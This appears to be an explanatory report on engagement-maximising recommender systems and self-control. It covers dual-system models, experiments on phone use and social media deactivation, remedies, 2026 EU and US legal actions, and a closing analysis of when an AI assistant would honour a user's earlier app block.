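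### Two systems and one session

In the model, a user works through a stream of items such as posts or videos. Two decision processes share control, much as in the planner-doer model. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item the user has just seen. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
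- W is what the user would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness.

A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user sees 1/(1−q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. After that the user has had enough, but can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This second phase lasts p/(1−p) items on average, and each one gives system 2 nothing and costs W. Adding the phases gives

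expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

System 2 is sophisticated, so it foresees the second phase and stays away if expected utility is negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the model gives these results:

| p | Expected utility | Expected session length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 4 |
| Above 2/3 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

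If a platform gradually made its content more moreish, a user's sessions would double in length and then the user would quit. Just before quitting, their long sessions would make them look like one of the platform's most satisfied customers. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how moreish its content is, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

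### What session length leaves out

The platform could also have lengthened sessions from 2 items to 3 by raising q from 0.5 to 2/3 and keeping p at zero. Utility would have risen from 2 to 3 instead of falling to 1. Sessions average 3 items in both cases, so no one can tell from the average which change the platform has made.

More detailed data on session length don't help either, because swapping the values of p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. With v = 2 and W = 1, a platform with q = 2/3 and p = 0.5 gives its users a utility of 2, while one with q = 0.5 and p = 2/3 gives them a utility of 0. Sessions average 4 items on both platforms.

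The formula for session length doesn't include an item's value, v. If v rose from 2 to 3, with q = 0.5 and p = 0, utility would double but session length would stay the same. A platform that judged changes by session length would therefore see no reason to improve its videos unless the improvement also held people's interest for longer.

This can cause trouble even without impulses. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. Suppose the short version has v = 2 and q = 0.5, and the padded one has v = 1.2 and q = 0.8. With p = 0, people watch 5 items with the padded version and 2 with the short one, but the padded version is worth 1 to them and the short one is worth 2.

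Collecting more behavioural data may make the problem worse. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that signals available in large volumes, such as clicks and views, disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. If so, more data mostly gives a platform a more precise estimate of what people do on impulse.

### When engagement and welfare rise together

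If a platform's changes raise only v and q, longer sessions mean happier users. More moreish content can also be more valuable to system 2, a case that Kleinberg and colleagues consider. The table shows an example with q = 0.5, W = 1 and v = 2 + 2p.

| p | v | Expected utility | Expected session length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.84 | 3.7 | About 0 | 7.4 |

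Up to p = 0.5, the user gains from more moreish content, because the extra value of each item outweighs the harm from staying too long. After that, sessions more than double in length and the user loses everything they had gained. The platform would therefore serve the user badly here if it either removed everything that appeals to impulse or maximised engagement.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly the same value. Suppose moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.1 and every item has a value (v) of 2. The user then loses at most about 0.22 by getting the most engaging content instead of the best. The guarantee weakens quickly when values vary. If they range from 1.9 to 2.1 and the best content would hold the user for 4 items, the limit on the loss rises to about 1.03. The platform can't tell from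 session lengths whether these conditions hold, because they concern p and v.

### Evidence from outside the session

A few survey answers could show what a large log can't. Take the two platforms with identical session lengths, and suppose that users report after each session how much it was worth to them, taking into account what else they could have done with the time. The model predicts these average answers:

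| Session length | q = 2/3, p = 0.5 | q = 0.5, p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 items | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 items | 5.2 | −3.2 |

A long session usually means that the user stayed interested on the first platform, and that they couldn't stop on the second. The platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. Someone who wanted 2 items and saw 4 on average saw 2 extra, so p/(1−p) = 2 and p is 2/3. Both methods assume that the answers come from system 2, but someone who rates a session while still absorbed in it may give system 1's opinion.

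Counting users also helps, because people with something better to do leave first. Suppose three users have outside options worth 0.5, 1 and 1.5 per item, with v = 2 and q = 0.5. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the third user quits. The average session among those who remain grows from 2.4 to 3 items, which a platform that looked only at active users would count as an improvement, but total viewing falls from 7.3 items to 6.

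Design changes can reveal moreishness too. Autoplay raises p because it gives system 2 fewer chances to step in. A reminder to take a break lowers p, and if many users leave when they see one, they were probably staying on impulse. In the model, mixing content averages its parameters. On the worse of the two platforms, replacing one item in five with a break that has no value, no appeal to system 1 and no chance of satisfying the user's interest would raise utility from 0 to 0.36 and shorten the average session from 4 items to 3.6.

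A longer list of suggestions is more likely to contain something system 2 values, but also something that appeals to system 1. If each suggestion independently has a 20 percent chance of triggering an impulse, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent with five suggestions and 89 percent with ten. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, the list that maximises engagement tends to be longer than the one that is best for the user. They also construct an exception, in which a longer list makes users more careful about staying, so they watch less and benefit more.

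### What the argument takes for granted

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a benevolent platform to show that good intentions aren't enough. A platform that earned money from viewing time would deliberately choose p = 2/3 in the first example. Knowing more about its users would then only help it find the point just before they quit. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that their model is useful in this case too, because regulators need to know which practices do the damage.

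The examples also assume that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones, which is one answer to which self should count. Suppose instead that the impulsive viewing gives real pleasure, worth e per item, and that this pleasure counts. The second phase then changes utility by (e − W) per item. With p = 0.5 in the first example, the session is worth 1 if e is 0, but 2.5 if e is 1.5. When e is 1.5, staying longer than planned makes the person better off, and the platform is right to encourage it.

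The user's foresight matters just as much. Someone who believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.75 expects a session to be worth 1, but on average it is worth −1. They keep coming back until they notice, and until then the risk of losing them doesn't limit how moreish the platform can become. The gym members expected to visit far more often than they did, which suggests that such errors are common, though people may learn faster about something they do every day. The model also leaves out habits, since it assumes that past viewing doesn't change what a person enjoys or how hard they find it to stop.

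### Teaching the algorithm

Users who know that an algorithm learns from them can try to influence what it learns. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Ali Shirali studies an algorithm that simply maximises engagement, and asks how far ahead a user must plan for this to be worthwhile. The user's system 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm knows what kinds of user there are, and after each response it updates its guess about which kind this user is.

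In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while they work but also likes a singer whose songs distract them. Suppose recommending calm music is worth 10 to them and recommending the singer is worth 8, but they listen to the singer for twice as long. Most other users want the singer, so the algorithm recommends the singer by default.

Refusing the singer once shows the algorithm that this user is different. It costs 8 now and gains 2 on every later recommendation. If the user discounts by δ per recommendation, always accepting the singer is worth 8/(1−δ), and refusing once and then getting calm music is worth 10δ/(1−δ). Refusing is better if δ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1/(1−δ), roughly the number of recommendations ahead that the user takes into account. The critical horizon is

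value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item),

which is 10/2 = 5 here. If the singer were worth 9, it would be 10, and if the singer were worth 5, it would be only 2. Steering therefore takes the most foresight when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time. Over 100 recommendations they get 800 in total, compared with 990 for someone who refuses once at the start.

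The critical horizon applies only when other users' tastes dominate. If enough people want calm music and would refuse the singer, the algorithm does best by recommending calm music from the start, and nobody has to give anything up.

### Why an extra click helps

Shirali then adds a button that users can press to show that they don't want an item. The press itself brings no direct benefit and leaves the user slightly worse off. Without the button, the user can only show this by refusing the singer, which means giving up the whole 8. With it, they can show it and still listen some of the time.

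The user can't listen to the singer every time, though, because the algorithm would keep recommending the singer as long as that produced more listening, even if it had exact information about what the user wanted. The singer keeps them listening twice as long, so they have to accept the singer slightly less than half the time to change the recommendations. If pressing the button lowers their payoff by 1, the first step is then worth about 8/2 − 1 = 3 instead of 0, and the critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.5.

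The button helps less when the temptation is stronger. If the user listened to the singer for ten times as long as to calm music, they could accept the singer only a tenth of the time, which is worth 0.8. That is less than what they lose by pressing the button, so they would do better to refuse outright.

The users in Shirali's model discount exponentially. Present bias makes steering the algorithm much harder, because a user can always put off refusing until the next recommendation. In the music example, a user who refuses now instead of next time loses 8 immediately and gains 10 one step later. A naive person with β = 0.75, the pooled estimate for non-monetary rewards, values that gain at 7.5 at most. They therefore accept the singer every time, expecting to refuse the next time, however much they care about the distant future. With the one-click button, a user who acts now instead of next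 time loses 5 and gains 7 one step later. The same person values that gain at up to 5.25, so they would press the button at once if their δ is close to 1.

These results come from mathematical analysis, not from experiments with users. Shirali assumes that people know how much they value each kind of content and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. An engineer who wants quick answers may have to cut off long conversations to teach an assistant that maximises engagement to be brief. Someone using a therapy chatbot may prefer constant reassurance in the moment, although it delays their progress.

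### Learning from return visits

Impulse partly determines when people leave a platform, but their decision to come back may be better evidence of what they value. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user returns whenever expected utility is positive, so a return shows only that the user expects the platform to be better than nothing. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) allows the frequency of visits to rise and fall with the quality of past ones.

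They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate at which a user arrives is a constant plus a contribution from every past visit. A visit that ended s units of time ago contributes

n₁r₁e^(−r₁s) + n₂r₂e^(−r₂s).

The first term is the pull of impulse and the second is the pull of lasting value. n₁ and n₂ are the average numbers of extra visits that each pull directly produces, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which the pulls fade. Agarwal and colleagues assume that impulse fades faster, so r₁ is larger than r₂. With n₁ = n₂ = 0.25, r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 1, the pull of impulse is four times as strong as the pull of value just after a visit, but a fifth as strong one unit of time later.

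The content of a visit determines n₁ and n₂. Each item has known features, such as its topic and style, and each user has two unknown sets of weights on those features, one for impulse and one for value. If someone returns in short bursts after watching gossip videos but keeps returning for longer after science videos, the method gives gossip a high impulse weight and science a high value weight. The platform can then rank items by value alone.

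Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits would identify both sets of weights. The two pulls must fade at different rates, and the content must vary enough to separate the effects of different features. What the platform shows must also not depend on when the user visited before. That last condition is hard to meet because most recommender systems respond to recent behaviour.

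Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose visits followed the model exactly. The estimates improved with more data, but the weights were badly wrong when the pulls of impulse and value faded at the same rate. Recommending items by estimated value gave users the highest utility possible in the simulation. Recommending by engagement, which was represented as the sum of impulse and value, gave about half as much, even when impulse and value were only slightly opposed.

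The simulations used far more data than a platform could expect to get from one person. In the test of different fading rates, Agarwal and colleagues used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many visits. They suggest combining data from similar users, but this would help only if those users were tempted by the same things and also valued the same things.

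The method also assumes that the longer-lasting of two pulls reflects what the person values, which can't be confirmed from data on visits. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. If someone returned every day for months out of a habit they wanted to break, the method would count the habit as lasting value. The researchers still expect return visits to be a better guide to what people value than engagement, on average, and cite evidence that people tend to keep using services they find useful.

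Return visits are also less informative once a platform tries to maximise them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform can raise its number of daily users by making every session so moreish that people come back on impulse alone. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system, for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, that prioritises items people are likely to save and come back to. Saving an item is closer to making a plan than watching the next video is, but the paper notes that notifications and reminders can also bring people back.

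*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that shallow, high-volume browsing is often a misleading sign of whether people will stay with a platform, and that saving items and engaging deeply with varied content are better signs. The median gap before the next visit was also about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions longer than 5 minutes than after shorter ones. This comparison is observational, so it may only reflect that heavy users have longer sessions and more of them. A quick return also fits both pulls in Agarwal and colleagues' model, since someone who is back within hours may have found the last session useful or may have picked up their phone without thinking.

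## What do experiments on digital platforms show, and which remedies work?

Experiments can measure what people value more accurately than logs of visits can, because researchers can change the conditions of use and ask people in advance what they want. *Digital Addiction*, a 2021 working paper published in a journal in 2022, reports the most detailed experiment so far. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020 and had them install an app that recorded screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, where participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day.

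### A bonus and a limit

The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other:

- Bonus: a quarter of participants could earn $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This works out at $2.50 for each hour they stayed off the apps. They heard about the offer three weeks before it began.
- Limit: 60 percent of participants could set a daily time limit for each app over 12 weeks. Changes took effect only the next day. Someone who hit a limit could buy more time by waiting 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or could not get more at all, depending on a second random draw.

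While the bonus was running, people used the six apps 56 minutes a day (39 percent) less than the control group. In the three weeks after the bonus ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as habit formation, meaning that using the apps today increases the desire to use them later. They acknowledge that people may also have learned something during the bonus, or let online friendships lapse.

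Participants predicted these lasting effects accurately but hardly acted on them. Someone who expects a bonus for using their phone less, starting in three weeks, should cut down now, because a weaker habit will be easier to resist. According to the researchers' model, people who fully took this into account would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the bonus began. Participants cut theirs by about 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period.

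The limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, although participants were not paid to set them. In the last three weeks, 78 percent of the group still had limits that would have restricted their use before the experiment. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Keeping to their limits would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day across all their apps, but they often asked for more time.

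Free commitment devices can attract people who don't really want them, as Carrera and colleagues found with gym contracts. Allcott and colleagues think this is less of a problem with limits on phone use, because people kept their limits for weeks instead of accepting an unfamiliar offer once. People who said they wanted to use their phones less also set tighter limits.

The control group underestimated its use by only about 6 minutes a day, and the researchers calculate that people underestimated the temptation to use the apps by about a quarter. The gym members in Carrera and colleagues' study underestimated their bias by about two-thirds. Daily practice may make people better at predicting their phone use, but the surveys also reminded participants of their recent screen time just before they made their predictions.

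### Where the figure of 31 percent comes from

The experiment's best-known result is an estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. This is how much use would fall in the long run if people always used the apps as much as they would have chosen in advance. The figure was calculated in three steps, not observed directly.

The first step is to estimate temptation in dollars. The bonus of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar per hour. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, as much as a charge of $1.09 an hour would. On this estimate, the apps seem $1.09 an hour more attractive in the moment than they did in advance.

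The second step measures the habit. After the bonus ended, 19 minutes of the 56-minute effect remained, so 0.34 of a change in use carries over into the next three weeks. If a share s of the habit then lasts through each further period, the effect in the last period should be 0.34 × 19 + 0.34 × 56 × s. The observed effect was 12 minutes, so s is about 0.3.

The third step adds up the effects over time. A permanent cut of one minute weakens the habit enough to reduce use by another 0.34 + 0.34 × 0.3 + 0.34 × 0.3² + …, or about 0.49 minutes. That extra cut weakens the habit further, and so on, so the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.49), or 1.96 minutes. Multiplying this by 24.3 gives about 48 minutes, which is 31 percent of 153.

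The third step is the weakest. If habits worked this way under the limits, the effect should have grown from 24 minutes to about 33 in the second three weeks, and kept growing. Instead it shrank, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits and to payments. The 16 percent figure is therefore an experimental result, while the 31 percent figure depends on a model that didn't predict the later weeks well.

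The estimate may be too low, because it assumes that the limits removed all temptation, although people could often get around them. Most of the researchers' alternative calculations also give larger effects. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), restates the result from the same 2020 experiment as about one-third of use.

The loss per person is small even if the estimate is right. It rises from almost nothing for the first excess minute to a rate of $1.09 an hour for the last, so 24.3 excess minutes a day cost each person about 22 cents. That is $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 people would have given up for the limits. Across 240 million American users, the loss comes to $19 billion a year.

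Participants also differ widely from the average. The researchers estimate that temptation adds less than 10 minutes a day for 26 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Before the experiment, 42 percent said they used their phones the right amount. A platform that restricted everyone's use according to the average would limit many people who are content with their use and do too little for those who struggle most.

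### What happens when people leave a platform

In another kind of experiment, researchers pay people to stay off a platform entirely. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, published in 2020, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivating freed them about an hour a day. They knew less about the news but held less polarised political views, and they still used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

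They also reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, which is enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. The bonus in *Digital Addiction* raised well-being by the same amount, mainly through better concentration, with no clear effect on happiness or depression.

A much larger trial found smaller effects. Before the 2020 US presidential election, researchers working with Meta paid tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate for six weeks, and compared them with people who deactivated for only the first week. In a 2025 working paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and others reported that an index of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. Both studies took place just before elections, when political content may be more upsetting than usual.

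These trials don't show how much of people's use is a mistake. Deactivating an account removes the posts a person values along with the ones they can't resist, and the effects of losing each partly cancel out. The person's friends also stay on the platform, so someone might miss a party because the invitation was on Facebook, which wouldn't happen if everyone had left.

### Staying because everyone else does

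In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this rival explanation with more than 1,000 college students. They asked the students how much they would have to be paid to give up a platform for four weeks, first on their own and then along with most students at their college.

| Platform | To leave while others stay | For everyone to leave, including themselves |
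|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Would need to receive $59 | Would pay $28 |
| Instagram | Would need to receive $47 | Would pay $10 |

On average, then, students would rather the platforms didn't exist, but they use them because being the only one to leave is worse. This can happen even to students who have no present bias and no trouble putting down the phone, and they would have no reason to set a screen-time limit. A preference learner that observed a student's daily use would infer that TikTok was worth about $59 to them, when they would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave it.

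Social pressure can't be the whole explanation, though. When participants in *Digital Addiction* set limits, their friends' behaviour didn't change, so they were choosing to miss some of what others were doing. Social pressure and lapses of self-control may also reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues left such effects out of their model, and note that if one person's use encourages others, lapses of self-control will spread through a network and raise total use by more than they estimated.

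The right remedy depends on why someone stays on a platform. An individual remedy, such as a time limit, can help someone who can't stop scrolling, but someone who is there because their classmates are needs the classmates to leave too.

### What users say they want to see

The experiments discussed so far concern how long people spend on a platform. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied which posts a platform shows people. In February 2023 they collected posts from the Twitter feeds of 806 people. For each person, they compared the first ten or so posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with the most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants rated every post without knowing which feed it came from. The ratings included whether they wanted to see the post and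 how it made them feel.

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological feed, so ranking by engagement did give them something they wanted. But they liked the algorithm's political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Among political posts, 62 percent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38 percent. Readers said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents.

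Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the posts by the participants' answers. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but it favoured posts from people's own political side, so it could reinforce echo chambers. Ranking by stated preferences therefore gave people more of what they said they wanted, but potentially less of what might be good for them or for public debate.

The audit covered one platform at one time, and it did not test for time inconsistency. Someone who clicks on an infuriating post and later says they didn't want it may have given in to an impulse, or they may have clicked to find out whether it was worth reading and learned that it wasn't.

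### Whether survey answers are truer than clicks

Survey answers can also be unreliable. People may say they want fewer angry posts or less screen time because it sounds respectable. They also answer at one moment in the day, and someone who asks for less screen time at breakfast isn't yet facing the boredom of a long train ride without a phone.

Before the experiment in *Digital Addiction*, the researchers measured how much participants wanted to restrict their phone use and how addicted they felt. Both treatments improved a combined survey measure of phone use and well-being two to three times as much for people with above-average scores. This suggests that the early answers identified the people who would benefit, which the gym contracts failed to do. But benefit was also measured by survey, so people who like to describe themselves as struggling with their phones could produce the same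 pattern. The differences in actual screen time were in the same direction but less clear.

Choices that require giving something up are better evidence of what people want than clicks or survey answers. The participants who gave up money for limits had a reason not to exaggerate, and the amount they gave up was modest. A platform could run the same test on a small scale by asking a sample of users how much they would need to be paid to lose a feature such as autoplay, and occasionally carrying out the choice. Users who name a negative amount, meaning they would pay to lose the feature, want it gone.

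### Remedies compared

Self-set limits have the best evidence for reducing use in line with people's own plans, but in *Digital Addiction*, participants moved about half of the time they saved to other apps, where they had been less likely to set limits. The researchers also walked participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and they expect that offering the feature alone would reduce use less. Only about 5 percent of people who completed the first survey were already using an app to limit their phone use.

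In 2023 David Grüning and colleagues published a six-week study of an app that makes people wait briefly when they open a tempting app, then offers to close it. The 280 participants closed the tempting app 36 percent of the time, and by the sixth week they tried to open it 37 percent less often than in the first. This kind of friction leaves the choice to the user. But the study compared people only with their own first week, so part of the decline could have happened anyway.

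In 2024 Tom Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had worked at large platforms, reviewed the public evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, but that platforms can retain even more of them by also using measures of quality and surveys about individual posts. So a platform can sometimes act on what users say without hurting its business. They also found that changes in ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

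**User controls.** Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use the feed controls that platforms offer, but the signals from people who use them match survey responses well. Ali Shirali's model, in which a single click can steer an algorithm, describes what such a control could achieve if people used it and the platform acted on it.

**Feeds without personalisation.** During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Spending less time is an improvement only if users didn't want to spend that time on the platforms, and the experiment was not designed to test this.

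| Remedy | Measured effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for using apps less | 56 minutes a day less, and 12 minutes less three to six weeks after it ended | Somebody has to pay |
| Limits people set themselves | 22 minutes a day less | About half the time moves to other apps, and few people set limits unprompted |
| Leaving a platform | Well-being up by 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations | People lose what they value too, and their friends stay |
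| A pause before an app opens | People closed the app 36 percent of the time | Compares people with their own first week |
| Surveys in ranking | Less anger and hostility in the feed | May favour agreeable content, with little measurable effect on well-being |
| Chronological feed | Much less time on the platform | More untrustworthy content |

### What regulators have found

The main European law on the subject is the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. To enforce it, the European Commission first issues preliminary findings, which a company can examine and contest. Only a later decision can lead to a fine, of up to 6 percent of global turnover. As of November 2026, the Commission's findings on addictive design were all preliminary.

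The European Commission found on February 6 that TikTok's infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

On July 10 the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram, and told Meta to change key features or face a fine, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the features as infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. In late November the case was still open and Meta still disputed the allegations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting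 of illegal content*. Meta had just promised to change how users report illegal posts and appeal against removals, but those changes did not cover addictive design.

A third set of findings, on November 6, dealt directly with ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which users who interact with videos about sadness or body image get more of the same. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) reports that officials called this EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see.

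Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*, relaying Euronews, reports that the European Commission suggested TikTok stop using watch time to recommend videos. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, watch time cannot separate interest from impulse. The Commission also found that TikTok kept recommending similar videos after users had indicated that they weren't interested. If that is right, TikTok has the button recommended in Shirali's model, but pressing it does too little. If TikTok dropped watch time, it would still have to choose another signal, and likes and shares can be impulsive too.

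### What American courts have decided

In the United States, juries and settlements have moved faster than regulators. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, in the first of thousands of lawsuits over compulsive use to reach trial. The plaintiffs blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

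No second jury in the Los Angeles series has decided whether such features are to blame. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with two teenagers around the start of the next trial and said it stood by its record. Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on November 2, two days before opening statements (The Straits Times, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, 2026). A settlement doesn't establish whether a claim is true, and it keeps company documents and executives' testimony out of court.

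The largest penalty against Meta concerns a different issue. In October a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion after a jury found it liable for deceiving users about privacy and content moderation (Boston 25 News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta has said it will appeal.

The agreement with the most direct effect on design is Meta's August settlement with most US states, which had accused it of building Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Meta denied the allegations. Khaleej Times' *Meta to impose 2-hour daily limit, block teen Instagram, Facebook night use* (2026) sets out the terms, which needed a judge's approval:

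- Teenagers' accounts have a default limit of two hours a day across Meta's apps, not counting messaging and long videos.
- The apps are closed to them from midnight to 6 a.m., apart from messaging and settings.
- Only a parent can approve loosening either rule.
- Teenagers can choose a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm.
- Meta pays about $11.7 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion only if rival platforms sign comparable agreements.

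If the rivals sign, the night block grows to nine hours and the daily allowance falls to one hour per app, with a maximum of two hours across all apps. This would address two weaknesses of individual limits, because teenagers would gain less by switching apps and miss less by logging off when their peers were limited too. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Meta's chief legal officer said that success depends on the other platforms following its lead.

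No published experiment has tested this combination of rules. Participants in *Digital Addiction* chose limits to suit their own plans, whereas the settlement gives that choice to parents and regulators. A two-hour cap may also be too loose to change much. The adults in *Digital Addiction* averaged 93 minutes a day, 69 on Facebook and 24 on Instagram, so the cap would not have affected a typical participant on a typical day. It would mainly restrict the heaviest users, who may be the ones who most need help.

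## What should an AI assistant do when a plan and a later wish conflict?

At 9 p.m., a user asks an AI assistant to block a social media app until 7 a.m. At midnight, they ask it to unblock the app. They may want to scroll, which is what they set up the block to prevent. Or a neighbour may have just told them that their child's school might close tomorrow, and the school posts its announcements in the app. The request could be worded the same way in both cases.

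Suppose an hour of scrolling at midnight does harm worth 6, mostly through lost sleep, and missing the announcement does harm worth 30. Let p be the probability that the request is an impulse. Unblocking the app then costs the user 6p on average, and keeping it blocked costs 30(1 − p). The assistant should hold to the plan when

p × (harm of giving in) > (1 − p) × (harm of refusing),

which here means when p is above 30/36, or 83 percent. An assistant that is 80 percent sure it is dealing with an impulse should still unblock the app, because a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong concession.

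The harm of giving in depends on which of the person's selves should count. If the pleasure of scrolling makes up for 4 of the 6, the harm falls to 2, and the assistant should refuse only when p is above 94 percent.

### When a short delay beats both

The assistant could also tell the user to ask again in ten minutes. Suppose 60 percent of impulses pass in that time, and the wait does a harm of 3 to a parent with a real reason, because the parent starts phoning babysitters ten minutes later. The table shows the average harm of each response.

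| Chance of impulse (p) | Unblock now | Wait ten minutes | Keep blocked | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 21 | Unblock now |
| 80% | 4.8 | 2.5 | 6 | Wait |
| 95% | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | Keep blocked |

With these numbers, waiting is best whenever p is between 45 and 92 percent. Waiting can be best only if its harm, as a share of the harm of an outright refusal, is smaller than the share of impulses that pass. Here the shares are 10 and 60 percent. In a medical emergency, a ten-minute delay could be nearly as bad as a refusal, and then waiting would never be best.

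The 60 percent figure is invented. But with 36 percent, the rate at which Grüning and colleagues' participants closed the tempting app, the harm of waiting at p = 80 percent would be 3.7, still less than either alternative.

Unlike a timer, an assistant with access to the app can check whether the school has posted anything and tell the user. If that removes nine-tenths of the harm of refusing, the harm of keeping the app blocked falls to 0.6 at p = 80 percent. The assistant doesn't have to work out the user's motive, because it can meet the real need without reopening the feed.

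### What the assistant can learn from the request

Suppose four out of five of this user's midnight requests have been impulses, and tonight they mention the school. If they would give such a specific reason for 90 percent of real needs but only 15 percent of impulses, p falls from 80 to 40 percent and the assistant should unblock the app at once. But users learn which reasons work. If this user gave a convincing reason for 60 percent of their impulses, p would fall only to 73 percent, and waiting would be best again.

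People sometimes change their minds without new information or a sudden impulse. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured how often people reverse themselves when nothing is tempting them. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the 60 choices in each session appeared twice and were repeated in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

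Such reversals make it harder for a system to learn from feedback. The researchers' models had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for the steadiest participants. For the least stable group, errors also grew with time since training in three of four comparisons. Some participants used fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A system should rely on their early answers in the first case and their later answers in the second. The researchers conclude that it is rarely possible to tell the two apart from choices alone.

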